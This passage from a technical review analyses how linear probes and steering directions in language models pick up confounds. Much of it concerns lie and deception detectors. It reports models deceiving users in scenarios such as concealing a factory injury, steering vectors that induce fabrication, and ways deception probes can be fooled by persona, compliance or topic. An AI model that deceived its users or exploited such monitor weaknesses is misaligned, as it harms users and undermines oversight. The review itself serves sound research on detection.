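In an instruction-tuned model, a true answer is usually also the more likely one, and it usually fits the role the model is playing and complies with the instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets that reverse these relationships. They define a lie as an answer that contradicts the one the model gives as an ordinary assistant, even if the answer suits a persona the model has adopted.

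The main dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models, half given as a helpful assistant and half under one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Every true answer follows an assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting the persona. In a second version, both answers follow the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. However, the true answer is then unlikely and goes against the prompt's instructions.

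Three smaller sets reverse one relationship each:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains a game in which false answers earn points, with earlier rounds answered mostly falsely. The model then assigns a higher probability to the false answer in every test item.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt leaves open whether her reply will agree with that belief.
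- **Compliance:** the model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it. Other items require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the label.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high score means the probe ranks true answers above false ones. "Own prompt" means each answer follows the prompt that produced it.

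| Probe | Training contrast | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | True and false answers, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
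| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou RepE | Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
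| Cundy DolusChat | Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

A score far below 0.5 is more informative than a score near it. Suppose truth raises a probe's score by $T$ and compliance raises it by $K$. On ordinary data, a true, compliant answer scores $T + K$ higher than a false, noncompliant one, but on the reversed set, where the true answer is the noncompliant one, its lead is $T - K$. The Zou probe's 0.069 therefore means that it usually responds more to compliance than to truth. A score of 1.000 means that $T$ is larger than $K$ in this set, but $K$ may still be well above zero. The Self-Description probe's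 0.956 should not be counted as a success, because the same probe ranks false answers above true ones on the ordinary persona data.

The Cooney probe's AUROC was 0.901 when each answer followed its own prompt, 0.328 when both answers followed the persona prompt, and 0.991 when both followed the assistant prompt. Each shared prompt mismatches one of the two answers, so mismatch alone can't explain the drop under the persona prompt. The probe seems to track whether an answer fits the role.

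The pattern is less uniform in the other two models. On Llama, every earlier probe except Self-Description scored below 0.5 for compliance. The Cundy probe scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B, and the Cooney probe scored 0.990 on Gemma 4 31B. The same training contrast can therefore produce a direction that follows compliance in one model and truth in another.

The reversed sets have their own confounds. In the likelihood game, each question comes with a line giving the correct answer as the "factual assessment", so a probe could pass the test by detecting agreement with text in the prompt rather than truth.

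### How the new probe breaks the correlations

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. One third of the examples are affirmative statements and another third are negated, such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa". These two thirds vary truth and negation separately, because a statement containing "not" can be true or false.

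The remaining third are questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is then asked "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?". The researchers insert both possible answers and label "Yes" as honest. The false answer receives over 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so the honest answer is less likely and also violates the instruction. The researchers fit a logistic regression to the activation at the end-of-turn token, which is the same token in every example.

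They also added the changes one at a time, starting from the Marks/Bürger Truth probe. Reading the end-of-turn token instead of the statement's last token raised its score on the ordinary persona data from 0.628 to 0.900, but compliance only rose from 0.070 to 0.164. Adding the chat format didn't improve compliance either. Adding the contrary instructions raised compliance to 1.000 and the persona score to 0.981, even without the chemical facts among the statements. The improvement therefore seems to come from the extra contrast rather than the extra topic.

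Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores on the three reversed sets are unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove these confounds. The persona results are more informative because the probe's training data contained no personas. Its average AUROC on personas was at least 0.900 in all three models. The probe did worse on fictional worlds, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books when both answers followed the persona prompt.

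Passing the reversed tests doesn't guarantee success on the persona data, either, because researchers can reverse only the correlations they have thought of. On Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.990 on all three reversed sets but 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Something other than likelihood, stated belief or following a format rule must have caused the low score.

### The same words inside and outside self-description

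Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, kept the vocabulary fixed and changed what the model was writing about. Dadfar asked Llama 3.1 8B to examine its own processing and report any "glints", and separately to describe light glinting off a lake. Activations at the word "glint" had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 within self-descriptions, 0.97 within lake scenes and 0.53 between the two. Dadfar used the difference between the two mean activations as a direction for introspection.

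Using the same word on both sides removes that word's embedding from the difference, but the rest of the text still differs, with one side about computation and the other about scenery. The direction separated 20 new introspective prompts from 20 others almost completely. Dadfar attributes the one exception, a high score for a prompt about computer processors, to its frequent use of the word "processing". A direction for the topic of computing would also be expected to give that prompt a high score.

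Dadfar's main claim is that words in a model's self-descriptions track its activations. In 50 runs, Llama 3.1 70B wrote up to 1,000 numbered observations about what happens when it processes the question "what are you?". For each run, Dadfar counted words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular", and measured the autocorrelation of the activations, which is high when the length of the activation vector at one token predicts its length at the next. The word count correlated with the autocorrelation at 0.44.

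As a control, the model wrote 25 texts about roller coasters, knitting, music and other subjects that involve loops. These contained about 39 loop words each, compared with 4.4 in the self-descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.05. Words such as "surge" correlated with the largest activation in a run at 0.44 in self-descriptions, but also at 0.60 in control texts about ocean waves and electricity, so that relationship isn't specific to introspection.

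For "loop", the comparison is good evidence that using the word isn't enough to raise the autocorrelation, but weaker evidence that introspection is responsible. With only 25 control texts, the 95% interval around the control correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, and a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10. Dadfar also compared several word families with several activation measures, which makes it more likely that some pair would correlate by chance.

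The texts differ in layout as well as subject. Self-descriptions are long numbered lists, and repeating one sentence pattern could both add loop words and make activations more regular. The word "pull", the prompt's name for each numbered observation, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as the loop words. Dadfar used raw counts without adjusting for length, reasoning that deeper self-examination produces longer text. That may be true, but if length or repetition caused the correlation, a long list on any subject would show it too.

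Crossing subject with layout would separate their effects. Dadfar had already tested whether the numbered format alone produces introspective vocabulary by using it for descriptions of a forest at dawn, and found no such vocabulary. Measuring activations during numbered lists about roller coasters and during ordinary essays about the model itself would supply the two missing combinations.

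## Tests on natural text and unfamiliar topics

A crossed design controls only the surface properties that its designers thought to vary. Researchers can look for others by testing a direction on texts that differ from the extraction set in many ways at once, such as texts on new topics, prompts for new tasks, or sentences not written for the experiment. If the direction still separates the classes, a confound peculiar to the extraction set can't explain the separation. If it doesn't, the cause is harder to identify, because a direction can fail on new text for several reasons.

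### Holding out whole topics

Researchers usually test a probe by setting aside a random share of the texts and training on the rest. This shows whether the probe has memorised individual texts, but it does not reveal a topic confound, because the test and training texts have the same topics and the same link between topic and label.

Suppose a researcher has 80 replies on four topics.

| Topic | Deceptive | Honest |
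|---|---|---|
| Used cars | 18 | 2 |
| Insurance | 18 | 2 |
| Gardening | 2 | 18 |
| Cooking | 2 | 18 |

With a random split, a classifier that recognises only the topic would have an accuracy of about 90% and an AUROC of about 0.90, because replies about cars and insurance are mostly deceptive in both the training and test sets.

The researcher then trains on cars, gardening and cooking, and tests on the 20 insurance replies. The classifier gives all 20 the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A direction for deception would still rank most of the deceptive replies above the honest ones. She repeats the test, holding out each topic in turn, and averages the four AUROCs.

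She has to compute the AUROC within each topic. If she pooled the held-out replies about insurance and cooking, a classifier that had learned from the car replies to detect talk of prices could reach 0.90 again, because the same confound would be present in the new topics. She would also want more than two honest replies about insurance, because an AUROC based on two is very noisy.

For the same reason, any source, writer, task type or other feature that might coincide with the label should appear in the training set or the test set, but not both.

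### Unseen tasks and unseen instructions

*Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's activations predict that it will follow an instruction, and the results depended heavily on what was held out. The study combined 100 tasks, such as writing a joke about programmers, with five types of instruction that a program can check: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, repeat a word, contain placeholders in square brackets, or end with an exact phrase. Every type was paired with the same 100 tasks, so the type could not be inferred from the task.

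Heo and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the response would comply. In one test, they trained on 70 tasks and tested on the other 30. In the other, they trained on four instruction types and tested on the fifth. The first two columns of numbers show the AUROCs from these tests. The last column, calculated from the success rates they report, shows the AUROC of a classifier that uses only the prompt's instruction type.

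| Model | Unseen tasks | Unseen instruction type | Type alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Knowing the type is so useful because success rates differ greatly between types. Llama-2-7B-chat included the required keywords 79% of the time but avoided the forbidden ones only 19% of the time. It is unclear from the description of the first test whether its test set mixed the five types. If it did, the probes did slightly worse than a classifier that only recognises the type, and recognising the type would explain both results, because it would predict success well on new tasks but be useless within a single unfamiliar type. If each probe was trained and tested on one type, the scores are better evidence of a compliance signal specific to that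 type. Separate scores for each type on unseen tasks would settle the question.

Heo and colleagues conclude that there may be no general instruction-following direction. They also trained on 23 instruction types, in case four had been too few, but the average AUROC on unseen categories was still only 0.44 to 0.57 at the end of the prompt. Some categories scored far higher or lower, but these scores can rest on very few examples. For instance, Mistral's AUROC of 0.94 was for a punctuation instruction that it followed on roughly one of about 20 prompts (6%).

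They then tested what the direction represents. They took 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords and changed each in three ways: they replaced the task with a more familiar one, made the instruction easier, or had GPT-4 reword the prompt without changing its meaning. For each kind of change, they averaged the activations of five new versions, subtracted the original's activation, and computed the cosine between this difference and the instruction-following direction. In both Llama 2 models, rewording gave a higher cosine than the other two changes.

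They infer that success depends on how the model encodes a prompt's phrasing, which would help explain why rewording a prompt can make a model comply. But a lexical confound would produce the same cosines. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the rewordings that raised the projection also made the model comply more often. A confound would change the projection without changing compliance.

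Steering provides some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Adding it raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. The gains were small, and the direction came from a probe trained on the same prompts used to test steering, though the results were only slightly worse when the researchers used separate prompts for training and testing.

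### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers often build deception directions by telling a model to deceive, but a monitor would mainly need to detect a model that deceives without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two cases in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

In the instructed set, the system prompt describes a role and a fact, for example that a delivery vehicle needed remote help to finish its trip. It then tells the model to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to omit relevant information, and the user asks about the fact. The instruction determines each response's label. In the spontaneous set, the system prompt gives a fact and a reason to hide it. In one scenario, a faulty guard on a factory press has injured a worker, and reporting this will lead to heavy fines. The prompt doesn't mention honesty, and the model sometimes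 deceives the user. GPT-4.1 mini labelled these responses by their content. In a check on 120 responses, its labels matched a human rater's on 85% of judgements about fabrication and 82% about omission.

The instructed and spontaneous sets have different confounds. In the instructed set, every prompt for a deceptive answer contains the phrase "Answer questions deceptively", and no prompt for an honest answer does, so a probe can be perfectly accurate by detecting the instruction. The spontaneous prompts have no such phrase, but topic could still predict the label if the model deceives more readily about some subjects than others.

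Luikham computed a difference-in-means direction for each set. At layer 35, directions from the response tokens had a cosine between the two sets of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were 0.05 and 0.01. The response directions therefore seem to share a component, but it could represent contradiction of the prompt rather than deception, because a fabricated answer in either set contradicts a fact stated in the prompt.

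The table shows how well probes at layer 35 distinguished honest from deceptive examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.934 | 0.981 |
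| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, response | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.530 | 0.604 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than those trained on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels discouraged the probe from relying on features specific to one set. A simpler explanation is that a probe trained on the instructed set can learn to detect the instruction itself, which is absent from the spontaneous set. Training on the spontaneous set avoids this problem because there is no instruction to detect.

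The 0.893 is also the best score from several combinations of layer and token position, so it may be somewhat inflated. In one run, the same kind of probe scored 0.873 at layer 35 but exactly 0.500 at layers 20 and 25, the score a classifier gets when it gives every text the same label.

Steering gave a different asymmetry, in which the instructed directions were better at inducing fabrication but not omission. A judge model rated deception from 0 to 100. On spontaneous prompts, the direction from instructed fabrication raised the average rating for fabrication from 6 to 85, while the direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it only to 46. On prompts that told the model to be honest, the two directions raised it from 0 to 78 and 22, respectively. For omission, the instructed and spontaneous directions both raised the rating from 1 to just over 80 on the honest prompts, and the spontaneous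 direction had the larger effect on spontaneous prompts.

These steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost at right angles and a probe could barely predict spontaneous deception. A direction that fails to detect a behaviour can therefore still cause it. This is not very surprising for the instructed direction, because a vector that represents the instruction to deceive would probably make the model deceive.

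### Deception probes on other datasets

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether probes transfer between three kinds of deception in instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. The first dataset consists of factual questions, with system prompts that ask for honest or false answers. The second has role-play conversations with deceptive characters, and the third comes from the honesty benchmark MASK. Within each dataset, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Results varied much more when the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

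| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Questions → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → questions | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → questions | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

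Kumar interprets the low scores as evidence that different kinds of deception have separate representations. Separate representations could explain scores near 0.5, but not the score of 0.147. As in the reversed tests of von Klinski and colleagues, a score far below 0.5 suggests that the probe learned a confound whose relationship with the label reverses on the new data.

The first dataset provides more direct evidence of a confound. In 29% to 41% of its "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, so it may not have deceived anyone. The probes still distinguished these examples from honest ones almost perfectly. In the 27B model, the AUROC was 0.998 for the correct answers and 1.000 for the confirmed lies. Kumar acknowledges that the probe detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not it lies.

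Each probe in the table used the layer that worked best on its training set, but a different layer might work better on the test set. In the two largest models, retraining the probes at the test set's best layer did not improve the average AUROC. This suggests that layer choice was not the main problem, but the averages reported for the original probes, 0.711 and 0.602, do not match the corresponding entries in the transfer table, which average 0.575 and 0.418.

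The choice of layer did seem to matter in a test of writing style. When the 27B model answered the factual questions in eight styles, such as that of a pirate, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. A probe trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four, and Kumar attributes the earlier failure to narrow training data. But that probe used layer 34 instead of 27, and a probe trained at layer 34 without the extra styles averaged 0.921 on the same four. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the change of layer.

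Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that deception probes may respond to things that often accompany deception, such as high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play and negative sentiment. They note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their own probes can detect deception-related topics rather than deception. Von Klinski and colleagues later tested several of these probes.

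To test this, Gupta and colleagues applied two of those probes to texts written without any intent to deceive. Some were sarcastic or came from a game that allows only wrong answers. Others featured a character, such as a medieval peasant, who says false things out of ignorance. In a third group, the model recited, translated or paraphrased a deceptive line that someone had given it. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive.

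This is good evidence that the probes don't specifically detect an intent to deceive. It is weaker evidence that they detect topic, because the sarcastic and wrong answers are still false, and a probe for false statements should flag them. The recited and translated lines are a better test of topic, since the model is only passing on someone else's words. All the test texts are honest, so the results don't show whether the probes would rank deceptive texts with the same characters and subjects higher than honest ones. The single-class test sets of Wang and colleagues have the same limitation.

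### From isolated words to running text

Switching to a very different dataset changes the topic, task and style all at once. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, made a much smaller change by moving the same kind of word from isolation into ordinary sentences. They studied whether a model can reassemble a word that has been split into several tokens. Llama-2-7B normally receives "advanced" as one token, but researchers can split it into "ad" and "vanced", or "advance" and "d". After the first split, the model predicts almost the same next words as it does for the whole word. After the second, it seems to treat "d" as the start of a new word.

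They measured success by the cosine between activations near the end of the network for the split word and the whole word. They then kept only the fifth of split words with the highest cosines and the fifth with the lowest. Leaving out the middle 60% makes the classes easier to separate than they would be in a full sample.

A difference-in-means direction computed from isolated words, at each word's last token in layer 2, had an AUROC of 0.94 on other isolated words. The same direction had an AUROC of 0.91 on words in Wikipedia sentences, while a direction computed from words in sentences reached 0.97. The words used to compute the isolated-word direction did not appear in the sentence test, so word overlap can't explain its AUROC there. Across twelve models, this direction's AUROC on running text was within 0.04 of its AUROC on isolated words at the corresponding early layer.

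In deeper layers, the direction computed from isolated words did much worse on sentences than the one computed from sentences. The activations still contained information about success, but the isolated-word direction no longer captured it. Busigin and Pinter attribute this to context. In layer 2, the activation at the word's position holds little information from the rest of the sentence, so it resembles the activation of an isolated word. Later layers bring in more context and change how the activations encode success.

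The early-layer result therefore gives little reason to trust the deception directions, which came from much deeper layers. In addition, none of the twelve models is instruction-tuned, and the result concerns reassembling a word, which is a more local process than lying.

### Comparing directions from different topics

A transfer test measures whether a direction works on new topics. Researchers can also compute a second direction from the new topics and compare the two. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* does this for sentiment, using four pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on each of 25 topics. The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer. They split the other fifteen 100 times into groups of seven and eight, keeping each topic's four pairs together, and averaged the cosine between the two groups' directions.

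At the last token, average agreement across four models ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Where agreement was 0.10, a linear probe at the same layer still classified Yoruba messages on unseen topics with 62.5% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A probe can therefore perform above chance on new topics even when the mean-difference direction depends heavily on the choice of topics.

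Low agreement between directions could have causes other than a topic confound. Each direction came from only about 30 pairs, so noise alone can make two directions differ. Some of the disagreement could also come from differences in writing style, because three people per language each wrote about a different block of topics.

Mean differences agreed more closely than probe weights in all 23 comparisons across models, languages and reading positions, and the uncertainty interval for the difference in agreement excluded zero in 17. The probes still predicted sentiment, possibly because many different weight vectors can separate the same texts. A probe's accuracy is therefore little reason to treat its weight vector as the model's representation of sentiment.

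High agreement across topics can also be misleading. In AfroLlama, a model for African languages, the layer with the highest agreement for Yoruba scored 0.94, using the average over all tokens. But the sentiment direction at that layer had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length, so it almost certainly didn't represent sentiment. The researchers excluded layers where this absolute cosine was 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer for that combination.

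The source of the text also affected the direction. At the same layer and on the same topics, directions from native Hausa or Yoruba messages and from human translations of English messages had a median cosine of 0.34. When the researchers translated the native messages into English and back, the median cosine between the original and back-translated directions was 0.76. Much of the difference between native and translated text may therefore come from what people chose to write, since different people wrote the native and English messages independently, whereas back-translation keeps each message's content.

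### What a failed transfer can mean

When a direction fails on new text, the easiest explanation to check is a shifted threshold. This was part of the problem for the harmful-request probes that Tsatsos tested on OR-Bench. If accuracy is low but the AUROC is high, the direction still separates the classes, and a few labelled texts would be enough to set a new threshold.

If the AUROC is also low, the researcher may be reading the wrong token or layer. Trying others can reveal this, as long as the researcher chooses the token and layer using one part of the new data and reports the AUROC on another.

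The next step is to train a new probe on the new dataset. If that also fails, the activations may not contain the concept in a form that a linear probe can use, or the labels may be poor. If it succeeds, as it did in the deeper layers for words in sentences, the activations contain the information but the original direction does not capture it.

That result could mean either that the model represents the concept differently in the two datasets or that the original direction represented a confound. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to use texts like those in the extraction set and vary the concept while keeping the suspected confound fixed. For instructed deception, this means including the instruction to lie in every prompt and comparing false answers with true ones. A direction specific to instructed lies should score the false answers higher, while a direction for the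 instruction should score both about equally. The probes on factual questions gave both high scores, which favours a confound for that dataset.

If a single probe trained on both datasets does as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone, one direction is enough for both, even though training on either dataset alone did not find it. The two datasets may still share a confound, so this direction needs its own test on a third dataset, with topics and sources that appear in neither.

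## Subtracting word and topic components from a direction

A researcher who knows which word or topic contaminates a direction can estimate a vector for that confound and subtract it from the direction, without collecting new texts. This takes little work, but it can also remove part of the concept the direction is meant to represent, and it leaves in any confounds the researcher didn't identify.

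### Projection and its cost

Let $v$ be the direction and $w$ a vector for the nuisance, such as the word "kill". Projection subtracts the part of $v$ that lies along $w$:

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The result is at right angles to $w$, so steering with it no longer pushes the activations along $w$. To remove several nuisance vectors at once, we make them the columns of a matrix $W$ and subtract the part of $v$ that lies in the subspace they span:

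$$v' = v - W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top v$$

The inverse corrects for overlap between the nuisance vectors. Without it, if two of them overlapped, we would subtract the shared part twice. If "kill" and "murder" had identical vectors, subtracting both projections would reverse the direction's component along them instead of removing it.

Suppose the concept vector $c$ and the word vector $w$ both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, for example $c$ = (1, 0) and $w$ = (0.5, 0.866). As in the contamination formula, the mean difference is $v = c + g\,w$, where $g$ is the word's contribution. Projecting out $w$ removes $g\,w$, however large $g$ is, but it also subtracts $0.5\,w$ from $c$, which leaves (0.75, −0.433). This vector has 0.866 times the length of $c$ and points 30 degrees away from it. The change in angle affects steering, but the lost length hardly matters because researchers usually choose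 the steering strength separately.

Projection can therefore make a direction worse. It raises the cosine between the mean difference and $c$ from 0.73 to 0.87 when $g$ = 2.4, but lowers it from 0.98 to 0.87 when $g$ = 0.3. In this example, projection helps only if the word contributes more to the mean difference than the concept does.

Projection also requires an accurate estimate of $w$. For example, if $c$ and $w$ are at right angles, $g$ is 2.4, and the estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with the true $w$, projection can leave 44% of the word's contribution. The remaining component has a length of about 1.05, slightly more than the concept's.

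### An analogy direction that contained "Imagine"

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, used projection to correct a direction for explaining things by analogy. The extraction set contains paired requests to explain the same thing in two ways, such as "using an analogy" and "technically", and the direction is the difference between the two halves' mean activations at the last prompt token. Topics cancel because both halves cover the same 600 subjects, such as how bar codes work, but the difference in wording between the requests remains in the direction.

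Adding one copy of the analogy direction made instruction-tuned models use more analogies, but adding two copies made Gemma repeat the word "imagine". The word's count rose from at most 2 to between 37 and 40, and the overall quality score fell from 3.0 to 1.4 on a five-point scale. Xu traced the repetition to the unembedding direction of the token "Imagine", which is the vector that the model compares with its final activation to score that token as the next word. The component along this vector made up about 10% of the analogy direction's length in Gemma and 8% in Llama. There were smaller components along the unembedding directions of "think", "analogy" and "like".

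None of the request templates that Xu quotes contains the word "imagine", so an imbalance in the prompts probably isn't the source. More likely, the model was already preparing to begin its answer with that word, as the models of Gao and colleagues did with answer letters. Balancing the words in the prompts would not have prevented this.

Xu subtracted the projections onto the problematic tokens from the direction. At double strength, the count of "imagine" fell to between 3 and 6 in Gemma and from 4 to 1 in Llama. At still higher strengths, the cleaned direction sometimes made the models repeat "Okay" or "picture" instead.

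The subtraction shortened the direction by only 1% to 5%, and Xu concludes from this that the direction is mainly semantic rather than lexical. The change in length is poor evidence for that conclusion. Removing a component whose cosine with the direction is $\rho$ leaves $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the direction's length. A 5% loss therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.31, whereas two random vectors in Gemma-2-9B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

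A handful of tokens also covers only a small part of the lexical difference. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 50 mutually orthogonal token vectors. Removing any one of them shortens the direction by only 0.5%, but together they account for half of its squared length. The words "Okay" and "picture" suggest that at least some other tokens contributed here. Unembedding directions also correspond to words the model is about to write, while a word it has read, such as "analogy" in the request, may be represented along other directions in the residual stream.

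A component's length also doesn't indicate how much it affects behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a component that made up 15% of a direction's squared length accounted for almost the entire letter effect.

The steering results are better evidence for Xu's conclusion. Steering with the cleaned direction raised Gemma-2-9B's average rating for analogy quality from 2.74 to 3.53 out of 5 on 300 new subjects. In a smaller study with three models, human raters gave steered answers 3.16 and unsteered ones 1.32, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the component Xu removed. However, the steered answers still tend to open with phrases such as "Imagine you're on a train" and "Think of your skin as a barrier". A direction that only promoted such openings could produce the same ratings, because the model would have to complete the comparison. Giving every answer the same literal first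 sentence and rating only what follows would help distinguish this explanation from Xu's.

### Filtering by covariance

Projection requires a list of nuisance vectors. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, propose a filter that needs no such list. It uses texts for several concepts at once and keeps the directions along which the target concept's texts stand out from the rest. The algorithm has five steps:

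1. Average the activations for each concept, and then average these means to get the grand mean $\mu_G$. The unfiltered direction for target concept $t$ is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$.
2. Compute a scatter matrix for each concept $j$ from its $n_j$ texts: $S_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i (h_{j,i}-\mu_G)(h_{j,i}-\mu_G)^\top$. For any direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top S_j\,u$ is the texts' mean squared distance from the grand mean along $u$. It is large if the texts vary a lot along $u$ or if they all lie far to one side.
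3. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight $r$: $A_t = S_t - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{other}}$.
4. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues. The first is the direction with the highest value of $u^\top A_t\,u$, and each later one has the highest value at right angles to those before it.
5. Keep only the part of $\delta_t$ in the subspace of these eigenvectors: $v_t = UU^\top\delta_t$, where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors.

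Suppose there are ten concepts, and the target concept occurs only in its own texts. A confounding topic occurs in 90% of those texts and in 20% of the texts for each other concept. The target concept's vector has length 1, and the topic's vector is orthogonal to it and has length 3. The unfiltered direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.43 with the target concept's vector. If we keep one eigenvector, the filter raises this to only 0.49 with $r$ = 1 but to 0.99 with $r$ = 10.

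The weight matters so much because, along the concept, the target's scatter is 81 times the average for the other concepts, while along the topic it is only about 3 times the average. A weight of 10 therefore makes $A_t$ positive along the concept and negative along the topic.

### The planted-topic test

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by deliberately adding a topic confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as dog training, and grouped the instructions into five topics. One extraction set kept the natural mix of topics, while in another of the same size, about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

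On the skewed set, the unfiltered direction $\delta_t$ had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic, and the filtered direction had a cosine of 0.071. The table gives the steering scores, which combine ratings of the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. The filtered score for natural topics is calculated from the skewed score, which was reported to be 88% of it.

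| Direction | Natural topics | 90% one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.565 | 0.306 |
| Covariance filter | about 0.62 | 0.543 |
| Known topic direction removed | – | 0.583 |

The skew reduced the unfiltered direction's score by 46% and the filtered direction's by 12%. This is good evidence that the filter can remove a topic without topic labels. But the test was favorable to the method, because the other concepts' texts presumably covered many topics, so the variation among those texts could reveal the planted topic.

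### When the covariance filter fails

The filter depends on the other concepts' texts varying along the confound. If the topic in the ten-concept example occurred in none of the other texts, the target's scatter along it would be 92 times the others' average, more than along the concept. The unfiltered direction's cosine with the concept would be 0.35, and no value of $r$ would improve it. The filter could not separate the topic from the concept, because both occur only in the target's texts.

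The opposite problem arises when the other texts also vary in how strongly they express the target concept. Texts about contempt may contain a lot of anger, so penalising their scatter could remove part of an anger direction. Xenos and colleagues found that performance improved as they added up to 20 other concepts but declined at 50, and they suggest noise and correlated concepts as possible reasons for the decline.

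In an ordinary extraction set with only two halves, the grand mean lies midway between the two means, so both halves are equally far from it. With $r$ = 1, the squared distances cancel, and $A_t$ depends only on which half varies more within itself. A direction that separates the halves perfectly can therefore disappear if both halves vary equally along it.

Tuning on TruthfulQA, which contrasts truthful with untruthful statements, selected $r$ = 1 in five of six runs. The filtered directions still outscored every other steering method on this dataset. If the two kinds of statement were the only classes, that success can't come from the filter detecting how far apart they are.

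Filtered directions also had the highest scores among steering methods in all 12 combinations of three instruction-tuned models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, they scored 48% to 70% above the next best method. These scores are weaker evidence about confounds than the planted-topic test. The researchers tuned $k$ and $r$ for each concept, and in 5 of the 21 combinations of model and emotion the tuned value of $r$ was 0, which removes the penalty for other concepts' scatter. Some AxBench concepts are themselves lexical, such as prepositions or the word "what", and a direction can score well on the others by making the model use a concept's typical vocabulary.

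### Splitting a direction with a sparse autoencoder

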